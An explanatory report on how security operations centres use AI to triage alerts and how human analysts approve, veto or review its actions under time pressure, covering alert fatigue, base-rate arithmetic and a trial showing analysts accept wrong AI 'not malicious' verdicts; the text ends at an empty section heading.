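# Human oversight of AI security alerts and escalations under time pressure

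## What does a person decide in a security operations centre, and how long do they have?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its daily work is handling alerts, which are automated notices that some activity may be an attack. For example, a laptop has run an unfamiliar program, or an account has signed in from two countries within an hour. Nearly all alerts turn out to be harmless, and there are usually more of them than the team can examine. Companies therefore sell AI systems that make a first judgement of whether each alert is malicious or benign, a step called AI triage. Some also close alerts on their own or disconnect a suspicious computer from the network. People check the judgements, approve the riskier actions and take the cases that the software cannot settle. They have to be quick,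 because an attacker who is already inside keeps working while they decide.

### From detection to closure

Hubbard (2026), writing for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, divides the work of every SOC into collection, detection, triage, investigation and response. Suppose an attacker has persuaded an accounts clerk to reveal her password and signs in as her at two in the morning.

Software on the company's computers and a central log system compare activity with rules that the team wrote earlier. When a rule matches the odd sign-in, an alert appears before anyone has made a decision about it. Responses commonly begin this way. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 86% of respondents named alerts from software on individual computers as a trigger, 78% named automated alerts from the log system, and 77% named reports from ordinary users.

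The AI system then gathers context, such as whether the clerk is travelling and what her account did after signing in, and labels the alert. What happens next depends on the permissions the organisation has set. A benign label may close the alert without a person ever looking at it, or only move it down the queue.

If the alert reaches an analyst, she can close it, investigate further or escalate it to a more senior person, another team or a customer. If she believes the attack is real, someone must choose a containment action to limit it, such as disabling the clerk's account or isolating her laptop. Who may choose depends on how much damage a mistake would do. An analyst can often isolate one laptop on her own authority, but shutting down a payments server usually needs the agreement of a manager or whoever runs the server. Finally, someone closes the alert and records whether it was an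 attack. Teams use these verdicts to tune later filtering, so wrongly closing an alert may cause the system to suppress the same kind of alert in future.

### Tiers, rotas and outside providers

Larger SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division: Tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attackers. AI triage takes over much of the Tier 1 work.

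Many teams are too small to staff every hour of the week. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, found that 18% of SOCs had fewer than five full-time analysts. Four analysts working 40 hours each can cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours, even with one person on shift at a time. Such a team relies on an on-call rota, a list of who must answer the phone on which night. The person on call may be asleep when the approval request arrives, and may need to find a computer and read the case before answering. Sophos (2026), a security company that investigates incidents for customers, reports that attackers strike after hours, when these teams depend on the rota. Some large organisations avoid night shifts by passing work between offices in different time zones.

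Crowley found that organisations often hand monitoring to an outside provider, either only for off-hours or as a first line that sorts alerts and escalates some to internal staff. The provider may filter out almost all leads before notifying the customer. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) reports 14 million leads a day and about 36,000 customer notifications a year for the company's hunting team, or roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads. If the provider lacks the authority to disable a customer's account, the decision goes to the customer's on-call person, who has seen none of the earlier evidence.

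Handling a serious incident can require yet another group. Crowley describes SOCs with their own response team, organisations whose SOC and other staff switch into response roles when needed, and organisations with a separate response function. Each time a case is handed over, somebody new has to read it.

### Two errors and what they cost

A false positive is a benign event judged malicious. A false negative is an attack judged benign. It helps to say whose judgement is meant, because the detection rule, the AI system and the analyst each judge the same event and can each get it wrong. Ndichu and colleagues define the false positive rate for the analyst's verdict:

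$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{benign alerts judged malicious}}{\text{all benign alerts}}$$

The false negative rate is the number of attacks judged benign divided by the number of all attacks among the alerts. An alert that nobody judges is not counted in the numerator of either this rate or the false positive rate. Ndichu and colleagues count such alerts separately, but an unopened alert about a real attack does the same harm as a false negative.

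The harm from a false positive depends on the stage it reaches. At review, it takes up an analyst's time, typically most of an hour. At containment, it can lock an employee out of her account or stop a service that customers are using. Aaron Bugal, a field security chief at Sophos, acknowledged in an interview with PCQuest that restricting activity can disrupt legitimate work, but argued that some organisations would still take a reversible precaution rather than let a possible attack continue.

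A false negative is dangerous partly because it causes no immediate harm. The analyst closes an alert that might have exposed the attacker, the attack continues, and the team discovers it only through another alert or the damage itself. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a team avoids this. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to real attacks, so an analyst there who closed every alert unread would be right about 99.99% of the time but miss every attack.

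### Approval, veto and notice

An organisation that lets software contain attacks can give people one of three powers over it.

Under prior approval, the AI system sends a request ("disable this account?") and does not act until a person approves it. If nobody answers, the attacker keeps access to the account.

Under a veto, the system gives notice that it will disable the account after a response window of, say, five minutes unless someone objects. If nobody objects, the clerk loses access to her account, whether or not she was the one using it.

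With notice afterwards, the system disables the account at once and then informs an analyst, who can restore it. This works best when reversing the action also reverses the harm. An analyst can re-enable an account in seconds, but restarting a production line does not recover the output lost while it was stopped.

Practitioners call prior approval "human in the loop" and use "human on the loop" for automation that a person supervises. The second phrase does not distinguish between a person who can veto an action before it happens and one who is notified afterwards and can only reverse it, though the difference is important. Both veto and notice rely on pre-authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a named action under named conditions. A person still decides, but that person is a manager who gave permission weeks earlier without seeing the particular case.

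We can only estimate how common each arrangement is from surveys, most of which were run by sellers. In Kohgadai's survey, 44% of respondents let the AI system recommend actions for a human to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, a further 13% extended this to medium-risk actions, and 13% limited it to read-only triage. None gave it full unsupervised autonomy. The answers do not show whether humans could veto automatic actions or were only notified of them. Before an alert could be closed, 57% required a human to review the verdict. Providers seem to give their own systems more autonomy. According to PCQuest, autonomous functions review and close more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service.

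Kohgadai found that 40% of SOCs were running AI and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by another seller, Dropzone AI, in which 39% had it in full production. Crowley's survey, which had commercial sponsors but came from a training organisation, found 79% using AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% with those tools in a defined workflow. The difference represents analysts using AI without an agreed process. The three surveys asked different questions of different people, so the similarity of their figures for organised use, 36% to 40%, may be partly luck.

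### The attacker's clock

The most quoted measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, the interval between first access and the first move onto another machine. Until that move, defenders have only one computer to clean. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives yearly averages for the criminal intrusions the company observed, which fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84, 62, 48 and then 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) reports an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of 4 minutes, based on thousands of incidents that ReliaQuest, a rival company, investigated in 2025.

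Two companies with different customers reported average breakout times within five minutes of each other, which makes "about half an hour" believable, even though both profit from the conclusion that unaided people are too slow. The downward trend is harder to interpret. The average includes only intrusions in which the attacker got beyond the first machine, so if defenders became better at stopping slow attackers there, it would fall even if no attacker got faster. The trend probably reflects both faster attackers and better defence.

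Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 major incidents, found that attackers took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft "in the fastest cases". According to the press release in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), these cases are the fastest quarter of intrusions, for which the time was 285 minutes a year earlier.

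In one theft that CrowdStrike timed to the second, the attackers persuaded an employee of an American law firm by telephone to grant them remote access. They downloaded a file-transfer program after 2 minutes 24 seconds and ran it twenty seconds later, but a firewall blocked the connection without human approval. Ten seconds after the block, they switched to Google Drive, and at 4 minutes 3 seconds they began moving files there. The recorded transfer activity continued until 1 hour 25 minutes, and CrowdStrike's analysts detected the theft before it was complete. This group steals from the first machine and the shared folders it can reach, so breakout time is irrelevant to its attacks.

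*M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports an even smaller figure (Kutscher, 2026). The median time between one criminal group gaining access and handing it off to a second group was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The attackers have not necessarily stolen or encrypted anything by then. But routine malware alerts used to leave teams a working day before anyone dangerous arrived, and they no longer do. Kutscher advises teams to treat such alerts as high priority.

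Dwell time is the period an attacker spends inside a network before anyone detects the intrusion. Kutscher reports a median of 14 days for 2025, and 122 days for espionage cases. IT-Online (2026) reports that Sophos's median was three days. A faster approval would have made little difference in intrusions like these, because the defenders either had no alert or misjudged the one they had.

### The defenders' clock

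The best recent figures for human analysts come from Kohgadai's survey, but respondents estimated their own times, and the survey was for a company that sells a remedy for slow alert handling. Analysts take a median of 23 minutes to pick up an alert, and a mean of 55. A thorough investigation then takes a median of about 45 minutes and a mean of 75. The means are higher than the medians because some organisations are very slow.

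A senior vice president of ReliaQuest claimed a starker contrast, with containment taking an average of four minutes with the company's AI and automation and 16 hours without automation. ReliaQuest sells the product it is evaluating, and customers who automate containment may differ in many other ways from those who do not.

The attackers' and analysts' times are not directly comparable, because the attackers' times come from confirmed intrusions, while the analysts' times cover alerts in general, most of them routine. An alarming alert at the top of the queue presumably gets attention sooner than the median alert. The following timeline for the accounts clerk is therefore an illustration, and a somewhat pessimistic one. It combines Kohgadai's medians with three assumptions: the alert fires after 5 minutes, the on-call manager takes 15 minutes to answer, and the containment action takes 2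 minutes.

| Minute | Defenders | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Signs in with the clerk's password |
| 5 | Alert fires; AI triage labels it malicious within a minute | Explores the account |
| 28 | Analyst opens the alert | |
| 29 | | Reaches a second machine (CrowdStrike's average) |
| 72 | | Data starts to leave (limit of Palo Alto Networks' fastest quarter) |
| 73 | Analyst finishes investigating and asks the manager for approval | |
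| 88 | Manager approves | |
| 90 | Account disabled, machines isolated | |

Investigation takes 45 of the 85 minutes after the alert, waiting for somebody to pick up or reply takes 38, and the action itself takes 2. The total rises from 90 minutes to 152 if Kohgadai's means are used instead of the medians. AI that only helps the analyst is not enough, because users in the survey reported an average cut of about a third in investigation time, which brings containment forward only to minute 75.

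If the AI system investigates by itself as soon as the alert fires and takes 5 minutes, containment with prior approval comes at minute 27, just ahead of the average breakout. Waiting for the manager's reply takes 15 of the 22 minutes since the alert. A veto with a five-minute window would bring containment to minute 17, and acting first and giving notice afterwards would bring it to minute 12. All three are too late for a four-minute breakout, with or without a human, because the alert has not yet fired. All three would have cut short the theft from the law firm, while containment at minute 90 would have come about four minutes after the last recorded activity.

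## Why do analysts stop looking closely at alerts?

An analyst who opens an alert has good reason to expect no real attack behind it. Ndichu and colleagues cite a figure of 0.01% for alerts linked to real attacks. It comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed the records of a nine-person SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised 14,429,534 alerts, and 1,114 of them belonged to successful attacks. That is 0.0077%, which rounds to 0.01%. One break-in on a single morning in November 2021 set off 1,101 of the 1,114, a second attack set off 12 and a third set off one. On nearly all of the 578 days, as far as anyone knows, no alert came from a successful attack.

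The share also depends on what counts as an attack. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, mostly scans of the network for openings. The researchers could not explain a further 24%, which may include missed attacks. Their data leave out alerts from software on individual computers, and the facility keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, so a bank or a hospital would see a different mix.

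### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose that one alert in 10,000 is about a real attack, and that a filter (an AI system, say) decides which alerts reach an analyst. It passes on 95% of attacks and wrongly passes on 5% of benign alerts. Those sound like good numbers, but 5% of 9,999 is about 500 false alerts, and they arrive with at most one real one. The chance that a passed alert is real is

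$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 9{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{527}$$

Reading about 500 alerts at 20 minutes each takes about 167 hours, or more than four people's working week. Twenty minutes is less than half the median investigation time in Kohgadai's survey.

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. Ndichu and colleagues still list this problem among the main causes of alert fatigue, the decline in attention and care that follows long exposure to many alerts, most of them false.

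The next table changes one property of the filter at a time.

| Attacks passed | Benign alerts passed | False alerts to read | Chance that a passed alert is real | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 500 | 1 in 527 | 167 |
| 100% | 5% | 500 | 1 in 501 | 167 |
| 95% | 1% | 100 | 1 in 106 | 34 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 12 | 4 |

Halving the number of benign alerts that reach analysts nearly doubles the chance that an alert is a real attack, while catching every attack hardly changes it. But a stricter filter usually also screens out more real attacks, which analysts then never see.

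The example also explains why sellers and users of the same tool can quote very different figures. The seller of the first filter can truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 5%, because the filter lets through only 5% of all benign alerts. The analyst sees only the alerts that get through, so she can also truthfully complain that 99.8% of what she reads is false.

### What analysts mean by "99% false"

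*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners online and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of which monitor other organisations' networks for a fee. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and the researchers sorted the transcripts by theme. The sample is small, and it is not random because the researchers recruited through senior managers they could already reach, mostly in Britain and in the security industry. The study is good evidence of how analysts think about false alarms, but only weak evidence of how many there are.

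The 99% in the title was one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent said that one in 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Both shares are far above the 0.01% from Illinois, presumably because these respondents were describing alerts that had already passed some filtering, and because a threat need not be a successful attack.

Analysts told the interviewers that most false positives were what they called "benign triggers", in which the rule matched exactly what its writer intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. A rule that flags outdated versions of Java fires all day at a company that has decided to keep them. One provider had a customer that sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers submit to websites, so every sale set off an attack alarm, and the provider could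 not safely turn the rule off.

With help from two of the SOC's analysts, Yang and colleagues later found that benign triggers made up at least 49% of alerts. About 2.7 million came from outside firms testing the facility's defences with its permission, and 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it.

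This distinction may explain a disagreement in the research. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC staff, who did not regard false positives as a serious problem. In a later survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, but they split almost evenly on whether current intrusion detection systems were inadequate. Analysts can be tired of the furniture alarm and still not call it an error, because they think the tool is doing its job.

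Analysts also easily pick up bad habits from benign triggers. Unlike random errors, which could turn up anywhere, the alarm on the furniture website appears for the same reason every time, so the analyst learns to close it on sight. She is right to close the false alarms, but she may also dismiss the alert when somebody tries the real attack on the same website.

### How to measure alert fatigue

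Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures. The first is the false positive rate of the analyst's own verdicts. The second is the uninvestigated rate, the share of all alerts on which nobody makes a decision. The third is the fall in accuracy over a shift,

$$\Delta Q(t) = Q(0) - Q(t)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the proportion of correct verdicts after $t$ hours. On their definition, alert fatigue sets in when any of the three exceeds a limit that each SOC chooses for itself.

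These measures can look good even when an analyst misses every attack. If she closes every alert unread, her false positive rate is zero, no alert is left undecided, and her accuracy stays nearly perfect throughout the shift because attacks are so rare. The uninvestigated rate has the opposite weakness, because it rises whenever a team loses staff, even if the remaining analysts are attentive.

A SOC can rarely calculate from its own history what share of real attacks its analysts judge benign, because a handful of attacks in a year and a half is too few to reveal a trend. Most of what we know about the causes of fatigue therefore comes from laboratory studies, where researchers control the number of attacks. Fatigue has several separate causes, which call for different remedies.

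### Learned distrust

People respond less to warnings that are usually wrong. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises laboratory studies in which researchers told operators that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the operators complied with its alarms at roughly those rates. They also responded more slowly because they spent time verifying each alarm. Operators who could not verify alarms tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them, which took less effort but was less accurate.

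Those systems were all far more reliable than a queue in which one alert in 527 is real. An operator who matched her response rate to the share of real alerts would act on only one in 527, and that one would probably be a false alarm.

Analysts distrust alarms they cannot explain, as well as false ones. Interviewees repeatedly told Alahmadi and colleagues about commercial tools whose makers keep the detection logic secret, leaving analysts to guess from a one-sentence description why an alarm fired. One incident responder said they could not respect such an alarm. Interviewees had more respect for rules their own team had written for the specific network, and for alarms that combined evidence from several sources. Better explanations might therefore restore some trust even if the number of alerts stayed the same.

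Analysts are usually compared to hospital nurses, who also hear many alarms that need no treatment and have several demands on their attention at once, so one would expect them to develop a similar distrust. But a nurse can often check an alarm in seconds by looking at the patient, while an analyst has to reconstruct what happened on a distant machine from incomplete records. A patient who is getting worse will usually keep setting off the monitor, but an intruder may stop triggering alerts, or choose methods that he knows the staff ignore. Shorter alarm lists might help in both places, but a threshold that is safe on a ward may not be safe in a SOC, where intruders can deliberately stay just below it.

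### Rare attacks are harder to recognise

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are trying hard. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which participants looked for malicious emails without knowing how many to expect. The participants detected these emails less accurately when only 1% of the messages were malicious.

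*A Controlled Experiment* tested a less extreme difference with alerts. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The 52 participants, recruited from university computing lists, the security office and two security courses, played junior analysts. Each saw 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user signs in from two distant cities too close together in time, and decided whether to escalate each one. They had a guide with typical travel times and received no feedback, as in most real SOCs. One participant was excluded, leaving 51 in the analysis.

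| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in detecting attacks was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups detected attacks equally well, because the second group saw only seven true alarms, so a single miss lowered a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

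The paper's main result is that the share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% to 33%. Most of that drop comes from the larger number of false alarms, although the paper treats it as a decline in the analysts' performance. If the second group had behaved exactly like the first, they would have escalated about 78% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. With 7 true and 43 false alarms, each person would have made about 5.5 correct escalations and 8.6 wrong ones, so 39% would have been correct. The observed median was 33% and the mean 42%, so their judgement was about as good as the first group's. Participants did take 40% longer when more of the alarms were false.

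The experiment was also too short to reveal much about fatigue. It does suggest that as false alarms become more common, people slow down before they start missing more threats, and that detection suffers nearer the extreme rates that real SOCs face. Sawyer and Hancock found their effect only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

Lack of practice with real threats may be part of the reason. *A Controlled Experiment* describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which one group trained on alarms of which 52% were real threats, and another on alarms of which 12% were. When both groups then judged a set with 32% real threats, the first group caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms. People who have seen many attacks are better at recognizing one, and a SOC analyst may go months without seeing any.

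### Attention over time

During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss signs of submarines after about half an hour at the screen. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes how the psychologist Mackworth studied the problem experimentally. His subjects watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second and pressed a button whenever it took a double step. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists have since reproduced this decline, called the vigilance decrement, many times.

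*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) gives two reasons why a person watching for targets can miss more of them. She may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or she may start to require stronger evidence before reporting one. In a SOC, an analyst who has become worse at recognizing threats probably needs a break. A break would do little for an analyst who has become reluctant to escalate, perhaps because senior colleagues sent back her last dozen cases, since she may still recognize threats as well as ever.

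Researchers also disagree about what causes the decline. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes two kinds of theory, one in which sustained effort uses up mental resources and one in which a boring task lets the mind wander. I doubt SOC data could separate them, since a long queue of similar alerts is both tiring and dull.

The closest test on people who do this work is by McIntire and colleagues, and Guidetti and colleagues review it in detail. Twenty military and civilian cyber defenders completed four 40-minute sessions. They memorised three suspicious network addresses and pressed a button whenever one appeared, while watching a traffic graph for the moment it crossed a red line. Their performance fell as the session went on, and the decline could begin in under 20 minutes.

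Guidetti and colleagues doubt that the result applies to real shifts. The task required no security training, and active-duty defenders work about 10.5 hours a day, so 40 minutes of watching for three addresses may have been a welcome rest. The task also resembles only part of an analyst's job. Watching a dashboard or skimming a list of alert titles is much like watching Mackworth's clock, but an analyst who spends 45 minutes investigating one sign-in is solving a problem. We can learn little from the vigilance experiments about how well she does that in the seventh hour of her shift.

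The same researchers then built a more realistic simulation with three monitors and tasks that require some security knowledge. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) report that performance improved over time when the task was at its hardest from the start, and declined when the difficulty rose from its lowest to its highest level during the session. The improvement goes against the idea that attention always declines over time. The decline in the other condition could have come from the harder task, from fatigue, or from both. These results suggest that a sudden rise in workload may be more dangerous than a steadily heavy workload.

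An attacker could exploit that through a "prevalence denial" attack, which the review describes as flooding a SOC with harmless events to wear down its analysts and hide the real intrusion.

### Too little time

Even analysts who are neither bored nor distrustful leave some alerts unread because they don't have time. In Illinois, automatic blocking handled 45% of alerts, which left about 13,764 a day for analysts. If all nine members of the SOC had worked every day and done nothing else for eight hours, they would have had 19 seconds per alert. Participants in *A Controlled Experiment* took 16 to 21 seconds per alarm, for alarms that contained six pieces of information and came with a guide to the answer.

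Experienced analysts judge alerts fairly well when they have time to look closely. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own systems, outside the normal queue. The analysts made the correct decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Six cases at one SOC are too few to establish a general success rate. The poor explanations are still worrying, because an analyst who closes an alert for the wrong reason may write a suppression rule based on that reason.

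Interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts at outside providers also escalate many doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent if they miss a real one. This protects the analyst but leaves the customer's staff to examine the alarms, and they can then get used to false alarms too.

### Suppressing, skimming and sorting

Analysts cope by reading alerts selectively. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and heavy reliance on the severity scores that tools assign. They warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of respondents processed alerts according to severity. In the Prophet Security survey that Kohgadai described, 40% of respondents said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they lacked the resources to investigate the alerts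 (Davison, 2026, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*).

Selective reading is not negligent in itself when a team has more alerts than it can read. Suppressing alerts is reasonable when the rule is narrow and somebody has confirmed what causes them. For example, a team loses almost nothing by hiding scanning alerts from the address of the organisation's own scanner during its scheduled hours. Hiding alerts about all scanning by internal machines is dangerous. Such a rule would have hidden the first alert in the November 2021 break-in, which fired because the captured server was scanning 250 other machines.

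Even careful alert suppression loses information. The monitor in Illinois combined many scanning events by one attacker into a single alert, which shortened the queue but left out the list of machines scanned. When Yang and colleagues restored these details from connection records, the number of identifiable targets rose from about 18,000 to 69,000. The facility deletes those records after two years, so nobody could do the same for an older case.

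Sorting by severity is reasonable if real attacks tend to get high scores. Suppose the analyst in the earlier example has time for 100 of her 501 alerts. If she picks at random, she has about a 19% chance of reading the real one. If the score places real attacks in the top 100 four times out of five, her chance rises to 76%. But attacks that score low never reach her top 100, however many days she works, and an attacker who knows which techniques score low can choose them. Scores also often describe how bad an event would be if it were real, rather than how likely it is to be real.

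Yang and colleagues suggest looking for unusual combinations of alerts on one machine. The captured server produced 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine. All three attacks they could examine stood out for the rarity of their alerts. Three attacks, studied after the fact, are too few to show that ranking by rarity would work in advance, but it does use evidence that an analyst misses when reading alerts one by one.

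Another approach is to fix the rules that produce the alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes much of the unnecessary work to rules that are too broad. It also repeats the criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions, which manage the excess alerts only after the rules have produced them. An analyst in the Oxford interviews said that rules are broad because malware changes so quickly that their writers try to cover every possibility. A narrower rule would give the whole team fewer alerts to read, but it might miss the next variant.

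### How many alerts does nobody examine?

Survey estimates of the share of alerts that go uninvestigated or unaddressed range from about a quarter to almost two thirds. Davison reports that an average of 28% go uninvestigated for lack of time or resources. In the Dropzone AI survey that Kelly covers, 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and just 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that 63% go "unaddressed", based on a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security professionals. The companies behind all three surveys sell AI for this work, so they benefit from high figures.

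The survey questions differ, and so do the organisations. An alert that a filter closed automatically might count as addressed but not investigated, and one that an analyst skimmed might count as investigated but not fully investigated. About a quarter of the organisations in the Prophet Security survey received 50 alerts a day or fewer, while Vectra's figure for 2025 was 2,992 a day.

The method of averaging alone could explain a gap of this size. If one organisation receives 50 alerts a day and examines all of them, and another receives 3,000 and examines a third, the average of their unexamined shares is 33%, but 66% of all the alerts go unexamined. Respondents were also estimating, and people are unlikely to have an accurate count of the alerts they did not open.

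An unread alert does more harm when the attack sets off few others. If analysts skipped 63% of alerts at random, using the Vectra figure, they would almost certainly open at least one of the 1,101 alerts from the break-in in Illinois. They would miss all 12 alerts from the second attack about once in 250 times. The third attack, an internal account used for mining cryptocurrency, produced a single alert, which they would miss 63% of the time. Real analysts do not skip at random, and if they dismiss one kind of alert as noise, they may dismiss all 1,101 together. Even analysts who read every alert would have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, because network alerts could not detect them. Users or other sources reported those attacks.

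In the Prophet Security survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. That is plausible, but an analyst who opened the alert might not have recognised the attack.

The Vectra surveys allow a rough check on whether AI triage has reduced the backlog. *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (Cybersecurity Insiders, 2025) reports that 62% of alerts were ignored in the 2024 survey, and Techzine reports that daily alerts fell from 3,832 to 2,992 over the following year. If the surveys' percentages apply to those totals, unexamined alerts fell from about 2,380 a day to 1,880, and examined alerts fell from about 1,460 to 1,110. On these figures, the backlog shrank because fewer alerts arrived, while the share that analysts examined stayed about the same.

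AI may partly explain the smaller total, if it removed alerts before anyone counted them. In the 2025 survey, 95% of teams used AI to some extent, but it handled only 17% of the workload on average, and teams still spent 2.5 hours a day on triage.

According to Davison, 72% of organisations using AI in their SOC said they had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. A cut of a quarter would let the same staff examine a third more alerts in the same hours, so a team that had been examining 72% of its alerts could examine 96%. This assumes that the savings are real, that managers keep the freed hours in triage, and that nobody uses the spare capacity to switch on more detection rules. A convincing test would compare the number of unopened alerts in the logs of similar SOCs with and without AI triage, and would check separately how many of the alerts the AI closed were real attacks.

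## Do analysts catch the AI's mistakes?

Many organisations rely on a person to notice when the AI labels a real attack benign. In the best experiment so far, professional analysts missed 17% of a set of malicious emails without AI, and 46% when they saw a wrong verdict of "not malicious". Wrong verdicts of "malicious" made no clear difference.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated judgement without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an analyst might disable a clerk's account because the AI system labelled an ordinary sign-in malicious. In the second, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, an analyst might close an alert because the system labelled it benign, when a thief is using the clerk's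 password.

An analyst who follows wrong AI advice might have made the same mistake without it, so researchers need to separate the effect of the advice from ordinary error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on an identification task with an AI aid. It counted only the easy tasks, where participants were best able to notice wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the public followed wrong advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. Cadets aren't security analysts, but the gap suggests that the size of the bias depends on who checks the advice. Participants' practice scores made no clear difference.

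### Microsoft's trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested the company's AI system for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The AI system had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes to see how analysts handle them. He changed the verdict on malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached an explanation suited to a similar harmless email. He did the reverse with some harmless emails.

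After Bono dropped 13 people with very low scores, 167 outside analysts remained. Each judged 25 emails. Four malicious and 19 harmless emails had correct verdicts, one malicious email had a planted "not malicious" verdict, and one harmless email had a planted "malicious" verdict. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
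- The aware group (56 people) saw the AI's verdicts and explanations. The five emails with "malicious" verdicts came first.
- The blind group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, and did not know that an AI system had sorted them.

Bono told the aware group, accurately, that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts in their queue were correct. A right answer earned four points on a malicious email and one on a harmless email. He multiplied each person's percentiles for points and speed, then used the result to set payment. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70, the tenth after that $55, and everyone else who had made an honest effort $35.

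| Email | AI verdict | What the figures count | Control group | Aware group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | Caught the attack | 82% | 88% | 0.367 |
| Malicious | Wrong | Missed the attack | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |
| Harmless | Right | Answered "not malicious" | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Wrong | Answered "malicious" | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so 46% is about 26 of 56 analysts and 17% is 9 of 52. The difference is 29 points, with a rough 95% range of 12 to 46. The effect is very probably real, but the trial estimates its size only roughly. The trial also cannot show whether some analysts always defer to the AI or most defer occasionally.

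According to the abstract, analysts with AI "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The discussion section extends this claim to the agent's verdicts in general, which the second row of the table contradicts. The narrower claim is also weakly supported, because the six-point difference on wrong "malicious" verdicts has a rough 95% range from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

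Bono's other evidence against rubber-stamping is that the aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, 2.8 against 1.9. The paper labels these times as seconds, but two seconds is too short to open a folder of screenshots and attachments and judge an email. Minutes make sense, because five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50 minutes, and the paper gives 50.5 for the whole queue.

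### Why analysts accepted the benign verdicts

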